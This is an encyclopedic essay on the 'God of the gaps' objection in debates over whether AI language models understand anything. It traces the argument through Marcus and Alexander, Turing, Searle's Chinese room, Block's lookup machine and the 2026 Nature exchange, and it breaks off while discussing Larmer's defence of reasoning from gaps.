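# Task performance, genuine understanding and the "God of the gaps" objection in debates about AI

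## The dispute and its terms

The "God of the gaps" objection is an argument in debates about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand anything. Sceptics often support their doubts with tasks that people find easy and AI systems fail. Defenders answer that such failures keep disappearing, so doubts based on them have to narrow, much as some religious arguments did as science advanced. Most of the recent debate concerns large language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

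The best-known exchange began in January 2020, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had completed badly. One prompt described putting one cookie on each of four plates, and GPT-2 gave the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Marcus concluded that such systems could regurgitate knowledge but had "no real sense of time, or place, or causality". In June 2022 the essayist Scott Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to a later OpenAI model, an advanced version of GPT-3. He reported in *My Bet* that it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly they were marked, and that it now gave the correct total of four cookies. Alexander then tried six prompts that Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis had used against the original GPT-3 in August 2020, and scored the newer version at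 four and a half out of six.

Alexander saw a cycle in this. A company releases an impressive system, and a critic finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they need true intelligence. A bigger system of the same type then does those tasks, and the critic looks for new ones. Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he thought the general problems remained. The models still reasoned unreliably about physical objects and social situations, and still lost track of who people were and where things were. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many such failures within a day if they had unrestricted access to the forthcoming GPT-4.

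Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected to lose it. He had claimed only that particular flaws get fixed. By mid-2022 the two men agreed that old failures disappear and new ones turn up, but disagreed about what this was evidence of. Neither claimed to have settled the matter. Alexander allowed that Marcus might be right about some missing ingredient, and gave an example in Marcus's favor. If someone fixed the 1960s chatbot ELIZA so that it no longer answered a mid-conversation "Hello" as if the conversation were just starting, one could still fairly say that it had nothing like human intelligence. Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Alexander had wrongly attributed the word "prove" to him.

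Replies like Alexander's usually make two arguments without distinguishing them. One is that failure on particular tasks does not show a general lack of ability. A model may get the cookie question wrong because of its wording, or because the model is slightly too small, and neither cause is much evidence about what systems of that type can do.

The other argument is about the critics. If they replace every solved example with a fresh one, they seem to be moving the goalposts, or changing the standard for intelligence or understanding after a machine has met the old one. And if no success would ever change their minds, the examples were never their real reason for doubt. Marcus denies that this describes him. He says his goalposts are all in *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book he wrote with Davis, which went to press before they had heard of GPT-2. The online essay *Summits and Goalposts* calls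 the charge "too quick" in general and compares the critics' situation to a false summit, where a climber reaches a ridge and sees higher ground behind it. People who once thought some ability was sufficient for "reasoning" or "creativity" may likewise see a machine achieve it and discover that it was not sufficient, without having changed their standard.

### The phrase in theology

Christian writers coined the image of a "God of the gaps" to criticize other Christians. Henry Drummond, a nineteenth-century evangelical lecturer, complained in *Involution*, a chapter of *The Ascent of Man* (1894), about "reverent minds" who search the books of science for "gaps which they will fill up with God". He worried about what would happen to such a God when the gaps were full, but he also thought the approach was bad theology. He argued that reserving a few special points for divine action implies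 that God is absent everywhere else: "If God appears periodically, He disappears periodically." Drummond took evolution to be God's method of creation, so he thought a scientific explanation of a thing took nothing away from its divinity.

*Science and Religion in the Theology of Dietrich Bonhoeffer* (Holder, 2009) retells the standard historical case, that of Isaac Newton. Newton derived the laws of planetary motion from his own more basic laws, but he could not explain why the solar system is so stable, and he saw a need for God to be at work there. Pierre-Simon Laplace later offered a natural explanation, which removed that need. The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer learned of this history in prison from a book by the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. In a letter of 29 May 1944, Bonhoeffer concluded that if the frontiers of knowledge keep moving outward, a God placed beyond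 them is "continually in retreat". He wanted people to find God in what they know, and he refused to treat God as a stop-gap in matters of death, suffering and guilt as well as in science.

Ernest Barnes, the Bishop of Birmingham, wrote of a "God of the gaps in human knowledge" in 1933, and Charles Coulson, an Oxford mathematician and Methodist, made the phrase popular in the 1950s. Coulson observed that such gaps tend to shrink. He also objected to dividing territory between God and science at all. In a passage reproduced on the website Science Meets Religion, he compares the division to planting a hedge in "the country of the mind". He argues that the hedge makes no sense for a person who is both a scientist and a Christian, and that it invites science to take over the religious side field by field. In a 1958 lecture, Coulson said that the right policy when faced with something unexplained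 is "to become better scientists".

All of these men continued to believe in God, but they rejected one way of arguing for God. As Holder points out, an argument from the order of nature as a whole is logically different from an argument from a missing explanation. Likewise, showing that a sceptic about machine understanding has relied on temporary failures removes one reason for doubt but does not affect any others the sceptic may have.

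The analogy is also inexact. In theology, a gap is something that science has not explained, while in the AI debate it is a task that people can do and AI systems at a given date cannot. Laplace filled Newton's gap with an explanation, but engineers can close a gap in AI by training a larger model without anyone knowing how the model does the task.

### From God to machines and humans

The AI version of the phrase has no single author. An early use that closely fits this dispute comes from a 2022 online discussion in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The writer who started the discussion argued that there was no chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, by 2043. As evidence, he said that no language model he had found could reliably tell which animal "it" was in "The dog chased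 the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". A commenter gave GPT-3 each sentence five times, got ten correct answers, and wrote that this felt like a "god of the gaps" situation, in which anything that language models learn to do stops counting.

The writer conceded that examples of failure were not a strong form of argument. He said his main argument was that the models could write working Python code without, as he believed, using anything like the rules of Python's grammar, so their success with language was not evidence about grammar either. He then gave another example of failure anyway. If the moon is made of green cheese and cows chew cud, it trivially follows that the moon is made of green cheese, but GPT-3 kept answering that it does not, apparently because the moon is not made of cheese. With a good deal of coaching, the commenter got the right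 answer a little less than half the time and judged that the model was guessing. One of the writer's two examples did not hold up when somebody checked it, and the other was a real failure, at least for that model.

Other writers have applied the phrase to beliefs about human beings. L. M. Sacasas, who writes on technology and culture, describes a "human of the gaps" in a passage that David Walbert quoted on his website on 17 April 2026. The term refers to the habit of locating the essence of the human in whatever machines cannot yet do, whether physical, intellectual or creative. Sacasas thinks this is as misguided as looking for God in the gaps. In a related newsletter piece, *Do Not Resign From Life* (2026), he notes that aircraft fly faster and farther than the swallow-tailed kite, but this neither diminishes the bird nor means it should stop flying. He argues that people should likewise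 go on thinking and writing because these activities make them happy, whatever machines can do. Sacasas deliberately sets aside whether language models think. One could accept his view of human worth and still hold that the models understand nothing, or that they understand a great deal.

A 2026 essay published by The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organisation, similarly warns against a "humanity of the gaps". It says people claimed that AI would never be creative, translate idiom or win at the board game Go, and moved the line each time they were proved wrong. The author adds that people who define themselves by what machines cannot do have let the machines define them. Although the author rejects arguments from gaps, he or she is still firmly sceptical about AI, and holds that a language model cannot mean "I love you" or be accountable for what it says, because it has no single,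 finite life in which it could lose anything by its choices. Better test scores would not answer this objection.

Good Faith Media's *gods of the Gaps* (2026) instead uses the phrase against enthusiasts of AGI. The god is AGI itself, which they seek "in the gap of what technology has not yet achieved". This criticizes faith in future technology and has little to do with whether present systems understand. In the dispute over machine understanding, the God of the gaps objection is the narrower charge that a doubt about such understanding rests only on present failures and will shrink as developers overcome them.

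### Performance, competence and understanding

Judging whether a success or failure means anything requires distinguishing performance from competence. Performance is how well someone or something does on a particular test under particular conditions, while competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Performance can overstate competence, as when a student who doesn't know the subject passes an exam after seeing the answers beforehand, or understate it, as when an anxious student who knows the subject well freezes and fails.

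Both students have counterparts in the dispute between Marcus and Alexander. Marcus raised the possibility that OpenAI had added his published examples to the training data, which would make the newer model's passes resemble those of the student who had seen the answers. Alexander had tried to guard against this by testing each prompt alongside a similar one of his own. The newer model resembled the anxious student when given a prompt about someone who leaves keys in a pub, goes home, and begins a sentence with "My keys are now". The model placed the keys in a purse. Alexander thought the prompt was at fault, since people who write "now" in such a sentence usually mean that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, the model answered that they were on the table in the bar. A sceptic might reply that trying new wordings until the model gets the answer right is a lenient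 way to test it.

Davis also found the retest weak because Alexander had rerun only prompts that the older models failed, so he could not have noticed any that the newer model had started getting wrong. Because these models' answers vary between runs, retesting only past failures would show some improvement even in a model that had not changed. When Davis went through the full set of questions from 2020, he found fewer absurd answers and some real corrections, but some answers had become worse, and the overall gain was smaller than Alexander's six prompts had suggested.

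Researchers try to limit this latitude with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let them compare systems on equal terms. A system can still be like a student who has seen the answers, because a published benchmark's questions can end up in its training data.

An AI system's test results also need careful interpretation. Examiners can test a student on a few topics and infer the rest because human abilities tend to cluster. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes AI systems as doing excellently on some problems and failing surprisingly on similar ones. If that is right, an AI system's success on one task is weaker evidence about its ability on similar tasks than a person's success would be. The same applies to its failures, which limits what sceptics can infer from them.

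This debate is about understanding. To understand a subject is to grasp how its parts connect, well enough to handle new and counterfactual cases (what would happen if the plates were tilted, or if there were five of them). Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires anything more, such as a body or a particular kind of inner process. Intelligence is broader. It is the capacity to learn and to solve many kinds of problems, and a highly intelligent person may understand nothing of contract law. Consciousness is separate from both, and concerns whether a system has experiences, or whether there is anything it feels like to be that system. The arguments from failed and passed tests are not about consciousness.

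The practical importance of AI does not depend on whether it understands what it is doing, either. Mounk argues in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that if chatbots do in moments what took skilled people weeks, they will transform the world however they manage it. He may well be right about the consequences, but that leaves open whether chatbots understand their work.

The models in the 2022 exchanges are now far out of date. By December 2026 the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams of AI agents, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for generations. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Critics still find failures. *More problems of large language models* (June 2026) sorts them into thirteen kinds, gives an example of each, and invites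 readers to send in any it has missed.

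## Whether performance could be enough for understanding

Test results can be evidence about understanding only if understanding shows in what a system does. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have developed fairly detailed accounts of understanding, mostly without machines in mind, and on those accounts much of it does show in behavior.

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding differs from knowledge. A person can know many separate facts about a subject, but to understand it she must grasp how they relate, especially which facts explain others. He imagined someone who has learned how the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America and answers every question about it correctly. Kvanvig held that she understands the matter even if her beliefs are true only by luck.

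According to Stephen Grimm, someone who grasps how two things are connected can tell how changing one would change the other. Alison Hills breaks down understanding why something is so into six abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do both again in a similar case. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, adds that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what it implies without doing the calculation. For example, someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases sees at once that heating a sealed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises.

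An examiner could set questions on all of these abilities. Connectedness is the hardest to test, because each answer can be right while the answers together make no sense. *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, an online essay, compares language models to someone who has a bag of photographs of parts of a map but never assembles the map. It describes models defining a symbol one way early in a proof and using it another way later. A commenter proposed shuffling the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names and asking a model to sort them back into two proofs. Another replied that students and professional mathematicians lose track of their symbols too.

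An exam can't determine whether understanding consists of the abilities associated with it or is an inner state that normally produces them. If it consists of those abilities, a system that had all of them would understand. If it is an inner state, something else might produce the abilities, and a system could have them without understanding. Most of the philosophical argument about machines concerns this second possibility.

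### Turing's proposal

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a game, to avoid having to define "think". Turing considered it absurd to answer the question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words, because a Gallup poll could then settle it. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

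Turing had examinations in mind too, although the game sounds like a test of deception. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points to a passage where Turing compares a two-person version of the game to an oral examination, used to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An oral examiner can follow any answer with a question the candidate did not expect, which is a good way to test how the candidate handles Hills's similar but different cases. Turing also replied to long lists of things machines could supposedly never do, an early form of the argument from gaps.

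The significance of passing a Turing test depends on the judge. Rapaport uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and thinks language models can pass when an ordinary user chats with them but fail when an expert looks for weaknesses. Erika Johnson, who writes for the University of California San Diego, reports that in an experiment there in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. Because a machine cannot be more human than a human, this score partly measures how judges expect people to sound.

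Block had made a similar complaint in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. He recalled ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot of about two hundred lines of code that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges can also mark down an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. Block therefore offered defenders of the test a better definition without a judge, in which a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" because a paralysed person, or one who prefers to play dumb, is still intelligent. He then argued that even this definition is wrong.

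### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against inferring understanding from behaviour came a year before Block's. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. His example grew out of a planned visit to Yale, where researchers had written programs that answered questions about short stories. Bishop (2020) retells the example in detail in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*.

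Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. In time the rules become so good that his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands. To the people outside, his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones, but he does not understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

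The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies to Searle's argument. One is the systems reply, which says that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that this begs the question, because a man who had memorized such rules would have two sets of abilities, and his sincere report in English that he knows no Chinese would come from only one of them.

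The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols connect to things. This reply matters more now that language models take in images and sound. Searle answered that the camera's output would reach the man as more symbols. The brain simulator reply has the program copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that a man operating a huge set of water pipes in the same pattern would not understand Chinese either. The combination reply puts a simulated brain in a robot and treats the whole as one system. Searle granted that people would credit such a robot with a mind, but only until they learned how it worked.

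According to the other minds reply, people judge whether others understand Chinese by their behaviour, so they ought to judge computers the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what people attribute to someone when they say that person understands, not how they find out. According to the many mansions reply, future engineers will build whatever brains have that lets them understand. Searle agreed that they might, but thought this gave up the original claim, which was about programs.

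On Hills's account, the Chinese room as a whole does well, because it can explain a story in new words and say what would have happened if the story had gone differently. Searle thinks it still lacks intentionality, the property that makes a thought be about something. His argument gives no independent way to check whether the room has this property. It relies on the reader sharing the intuition that the man lacks it, and agreeing that nothing else in the room could have it.

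### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's counterexample uses only a machine. Suppose programmers give it a list of every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The judge types a remark, A. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with A and types whatever comes next, B. The judge types C, and the machine searches for a conversation that begins with A, B, C. It continues this way for the hour, with a sensible reply to whatever the judge types. By the improved definition it is intelligent, but all it does is look things up. Block said it has the intelligence of a toaster and credited the good conversation to the programmers.

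Block concluded from this that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. He distinguished it from prejudice in favor of human brains. It would be "crude human chauvinism", he argued, to call Martians unintelligent just because psychologists found that their minds worked on quite different principles, if they could converse, write for academic journals and make films as people do. He thought many kinds of processing could be intelligent, but not looking up whole conversations.

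The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Take a conversation of only 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for the first word, 10,000 for the second, and so on, which gives

10,000^100 = (10^4)^100 = 10^400

possible strings. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store a whole string, the universe would hold one string in every 10^320.

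That figure overstates the size of the table, because most of those strings are gibberish and the machine needs only one good reply to each remark. But the programmers must still include gibberish from the judge, since the machine has to handle whatever the judge types. If 50 of the 100 words are the judge's, there are 10^200 possible sequences of those words alone, and an hour of typing produces far more than 50 words.

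Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, held that since no table could be large enough, a machine that answered arbitrary questions about the causes of events in a story would need a compact representation of the story and an efficient way to extract answers from it, Bishop reports. The behavioural test therefore still provides evidence. A system of practical size that answers an enormous range of questions well cannot have stored an answer to each, so it must be working out at least some of them.

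The objection that Block's machine would be impossibly large doesn't rescue the test as a definition of intelligence. Block replied that his argument required "only that the machine be logically possible, not that it be feasible". If being intelligent simply meant responding sensibly, even an impossibly large machine would be intelligent if it responded sensibly. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the same point about language models in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He wrote that once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the right outputs, how large it must be is an open question, and language models prove that it can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's diagnosis and argues that the machine's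 use of language, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence.

The evidence also has limits. The arithmetic helps only when the questions come from a very large range. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, has 2,294 questions, and a table of their answers would fit on a memory stick. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that OpenAI examined a checked subset of these problems and found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions without working them out.

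Using a compact procedure is not enough for understanding either. A pocket calculator can add any two ten-digit numbers by using a short general procedure, without storing any of the roughly 10^20 possible sums. Few people would say that it understands arithmetic, because it can't explain a sum or apply one to a shopping bill. Ruling out a lookup table therefore leaves many other possible processes. To narrow them down, an examiner has to vary the questions in ways that would make a shallow procedure fail, or someone has to examine the system's internal workings.

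### The 2026 exchange in Nature

In February 2026, *Nature* published a modern version of Turing's case, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. The four work across philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They answer yes, claiming that current language models have general intelligence, meaning abilities across many domains with strong performance in each. They use ordinary humans as the standard for how much breadth and performance is enough.

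As Johnson summarizes it, they look for evidence at three levels rather than proposing a single decisive test. The first, the level of the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is superhuman performance, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that the models have met the first two and that few humans meet the third. They take general intelligence to be the best explanation of so much varied success.

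Their strongest point is that models should not have to meet a stricter standard than people do. When people judge whether a colleague has understanding, they "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", as Daily Nous quotes the article, and they do so on much weaker evidence than is available for the models. Many of the usual objections would also disqualify people. Humans misremember things and assert them confidently, and the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. The four also say that having a model of the world requires only "the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed", which is close to what Grimm means by grasping a connection.

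Maudlin answered that observers rely on more than behaviour when they infer that another person understands. They also know that the person has a human brain and grew up much as they did. He compared this to judging fruit in a grocery store, where a quick look is normally enough, but not for a shopper who knows that many skilled people have been making imitation fruit. This is a fair reason to ask for more evidence from machines than from people, but it leaves open how much would be enough. When another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, would persuade him by itself, Maudlin said no and cited the lookup table.

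Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, drew a related distinction between people and language models. Vannacci argued that nobody has another explanation for intelligent behaviour in people, but that intelligence isn't needed to explain the behaviour of language models, because engineers built them and know that they work by predicting text. Bergen, one of the four, had already denied that this is an explanation, because people built the systems and still "do not understand why we were successful". Knowing that a model learned by predicting text is a bit like knowing that the brain evolved by natural selection, which explains how the brain came about but not how it solves a problem. Vannacci would accept evidence of general intelligence only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. No computer could ever meet that requirement, and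 people would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely.

The reply most relevant to performance is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's response in *Nature*. They argue that similar outputs can come from quite different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them, but this does not show that the pigeons could reason about people.

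Their best evidence is a more recent study that Quattrociocchi co-wrote. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, and often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even where the material contained signs of uncertainty. So the agreement in ratings hid a difference in how the two groups had reached them.

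That is a good reason to distrust matching scores. But the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, such as how confident the answers were and what reasons came with them. Similarly, anyone who doubts that the pigeons can reason about people could give them a harder task. A better test shows the difference in the cases Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe. It would fail to do so only in an example like Block's, where two systems differ inside but match in everything they do or could do.

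The third position is that it may be too early to test. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser objects that the four never say what intelligence is. He says they define it as the ability to do "cognitive" tasks without explaining what makes a task cognitive, and so broadly that a good imitation would qualify. He compares them to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found some. The miner may have found gold, but his definition doesn't distinguish it from pyrite.

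This is Feser's strongest point, and the four are exposed to it because they rely on clear examples instead of a definition. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another. This definition makes testing look more promising, because examiners test that kind of reasoning all the time. He avoids that result by arguing that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so whatever they produce is simulated reasoning. *Turing cycles*, a short blog post, takes a more relaxed view and calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in *Nature* is yes in one sense and no in another.

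Some of the factual claims in this exchange now look outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that the models struggled with long stretches of reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the day-long software tasks that the strongest systems now complete. They also played down the mathematical results of the time, which included solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems, arguing that some of these had stayed open through obscurity and that the models were mostly recombining known techniques. But later in the year AI systems proved famous conjectures, which can't have stayed open through obscurity. The point about recombination is harder to judge, because human proofs also recombine known techniques.

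Some of their economic evidence was already old when they used it, since the studies of which workplace tasks AI can do date from 2023. The rest was from 2025: an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms reported meaningful returns from it. Both depend on how businesses use the models as well as what the models can do. Other premises have held up better. People still choose most of the problems and set most of the goals. The finding about confidence concerned particular models, so researchers would need to repeat the work on newer ones before calling it out of date. The later results help Chen and his colleagues, who had claimed only the first two levels of evidence and can now point to discoveries that belong near the third. They don't affect Feser's objection, because he never said that the machines would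 fail.

### Doubts that predict no failures

Feser's position shows why the God of the gaps objection does not apply to every sceptic. He thinks that more data and better algorithms may remove AI systems' errors, and that this would yield "a more convincing simulation". Searle's argument goes further by assuming perfect performance from the start, since the answers from his room are as good as a native speaker's. Neither argument depends on a gap in performance, so engineers cannot refute either by improving performance.

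Several writers combine this kind of doubt with predictions of failure, and it helps to consider the two separately. Bishop presents three arguments meant to cover every possible computer program. Two of them are the Chinese room and an argument from the physicist Roger Penrose, who builds on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof.

Penrose argues that no procedure captures everything mathematicians understand. Suppose a procedure A captures every reliable method they have for establishing that a computation never stops. Number all the computations that take one number as input, and call the pth one, run on the number n, C_p(n). A(p, n) shows that C_p(n) never stops by stopping itself. When A is applied to each computation running on its own number, A(n, n) depends on a single number, so it is in the list, say as the kth computation. Then A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation.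 If it stopped, it would show that it never stops, which is a contradiction, so it never stops. Mathematicians can see this, but A cannot show it, because A would have to stop to do so.

A common reply is that mathematicians can draw the conclusion only if they know that A is reliable, and nobody knows that about the whole of their own reasoning. They can establish only that if A is reliable, the computation never stops, and a machine can prove that too. Bishop notes that logicians have criticized the argument for decades without agreeing on where it goes wrong. The argument does imply that people can do something computers can't. But it includes no example of an ordinary theorem that machines can't prove, so the proofs of 2026 do not refute it, even if they make mathematics a less promising place to look for a human advantage.

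Bishop's remaining argument is about consciousness. Over a fixed period with known inputs, a running program passes through a single sequence of states. A simple counter, or even a rock, also passes through a sequence of states, which can be paired with the program's. If going through the sequence were enough for experience, rocks would have experiences too, which Bishop finds absurd. The argument bears on understanding only if understanding requires experience, as Bishop thinks it does. The pairing also covers only what actually happened. With different inputs, the program would have done something else, but the rock would have gone through the same states. Bishop has answered this objection for experience, but understanding, as the epistemologists describe it, is largely the ability to deal with changed cases.

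Bishop's three arguments do not imply that machines will make blunders. Yet he also cites blunders, such as Siri's handling of a request to add a "litre of books" to a shopping list, and he predicts that chatbots will always be prone to outrageous behaviour and that machines will remain unable to carry knowledge from one domain to another. These predictions are open to the God of the gaps objection. The second already looks doubtful, given systems that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. If it fails, his three arguments are unaffected, because they do not depend on it.

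In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith described their thesis that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence as "modal and universal". They accept that flaws in particular benchmarks cannot prove it. They argue instead that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour is non-ergodic, which means that what happens along one course of events need not match the average over all possible courses.

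Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from economics. A gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a single player who keeps going will typically lose about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, or about 0.949 per round. Guarantees about machine learning hold only when future cases statistically resemble the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that in human affairs future cases never do, so nobody can obtain a model adequate for general intelligence.

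Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to an earlier version of this argument in their book. He said they had shown at most that the task is impossible with current mathematics, and had not ruled out new kinds. He also doubted that a machine needs a perfect model. People drive cars, hold conversations and cope with surprises without predicting everything exactly, and he thought a machine that managed as well as they do would be intelligent enough. The second reply seems stronger, because a machine without a guarantee of success could still succeed, as people do.

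Landgrebe and Smith also predict that on constantly renewed tests, machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Taken literally, this prediction is already false. Because there are 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, almost any paragraph that a user types is absent from the training material, and models routinely handle such paragraphs. A model has also produced a proof of a previously unproved conjecture, and that proof was absent from its training material.

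They could answer that mathematics follows strict rules, so it is one of what they call logic systems, and that they meant a deeper novelty, the kind found in human life. They would then need to say in advance what counts as novel enough, which is difficult. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) explained why in reply to a similar claim, that models only interpolate between their training examples. The space of possible inputs has so many dimensions that nearly every new input falls outside the range of those examples, and nobody can say exactly what the training text covers. Without a definition, any success could be dismissed on the grounds that the task was not novel enough.

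Searle's position has factual premises, though it makes no prediction of this kind. He assumed as "an empirical fact" that certain brain processes produce intentionality. He also believed that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial machine could think if it had what he called causal powers equal to the brain's. So neuroscience ought to be relevant, but he gave no way to tell which of the brain's powers matter. Suppose that surgeons replaced some of a Chinese speaker's neurons with electronic parts that did the same job, and she went on talking and acting exactly as before. She would say that she still understood Chinese. On Searle's view she might be wrong, and nothing she said or did could show it.

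The claim that computers respond only to the form of symbols is more open to evidence. In one sense it is true of every computer, but in the same sense neurons respond only to chemicals and voltages, and Searle thinks that brains understand. He therefore needs some difference between what happens in brains and what happens in computers. Feser doesn't, because he holds that the human intellect is not material. Researchers can at least find out whether a model's internal states track the things its words are about, and whether those states guide its answers. A sceptic may reply that this is only more processing of form, but that sceptic can't then cite failed tests as support, because the doubt would be just as strong if the model never made a mistake.

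## The two arguments from gaps, premise by premise

Most sceptics cite tests that machines have failed, and their opponents cite the many failures that machines have since overcome. Both sides are therefore arguing from gaps. The sceptics infer a lack of understanding from a failed task, which we can call the argument from failure. Their opponents raise the God of the gaps objection, which relies on an argument from the record: they draw conclusions about the gaps still open from the ones that have closed.

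### Turing on disabilities

Turing (1950) dealt with an early form of the argument from failure in the same paper that introduced the imitation game. People would grant that machines could do everything he had mentioned, but say that nobody would ever make one do X. The examples of X he collected included being kind, having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

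Turing noted that people seldom gave support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, and each did one narrow job and was useless for a slightly different one, so people concluded that all machines must be like that. He attributed many of these limits to a lack of storage, since machines that could hold even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote. He compared the generalization to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

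Turing replied to some of the examples individually. He thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes rested on a confusion between breakdowns in the machinery and false conclusions. A machine in perfect working order can still reach false conclusions if it generalizes from limited evidence. He thought any attempt to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream would be idiotic, but he conceded that the inability to enjoy them might make friendship between people and machines harder.

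Turing also suspected that many of these objections were really doubts that the machine was conscious, so no performance of the task would have changed the objectors' minds. If someone described a method by which a machine could do one of these things, people were not impressed, because they thought any mechanical method must be "really rather base".

A year later, in the radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that speakers on this subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could imitate, but he declined to offer any. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine whose behaviour someone could in principle calculate, and he thought the brain might be such a machine. Machines had hardly any record of success for him to appeal to. He admitted that nobody knew how to program a computer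 to behave like a brain, and he called this the wisest ground for criticizing the description of computers as "electronic brains".

### The argument from failure

Present-day sceptics usually claim less than "never". Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system fails task X.
2. If the system understood the subject, it would probably succeed at X.
3. Therefore, the system probably does not understand the subject.

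Opponents sometimes dismiss this as an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a statement as false because nobody has proved it true. The philosopher Robert Larmer defended religious arguments against the same charge in *Is there anything wrong with "god of the gaps" reasoning?* (2002). He imagines that his son reports a Great Dane in the bathroom. Larmer looks, finds no dog and concludes that there isn't one. He explains that this is not an argument from ignorance, because he knows he would have seen a Great Dane if it had been there. The blog post *God (of the Gaps) is Dead* (2007) reproduces the passage. The inference is modus tollens: if P were true we would find Q, we do not find Q, so P is false. Another post, *Larmer on God of the Gaps reasoning* (2007), quotes his verdict that "there is nothing wrong with the reasoning typically involved" in such arguments.

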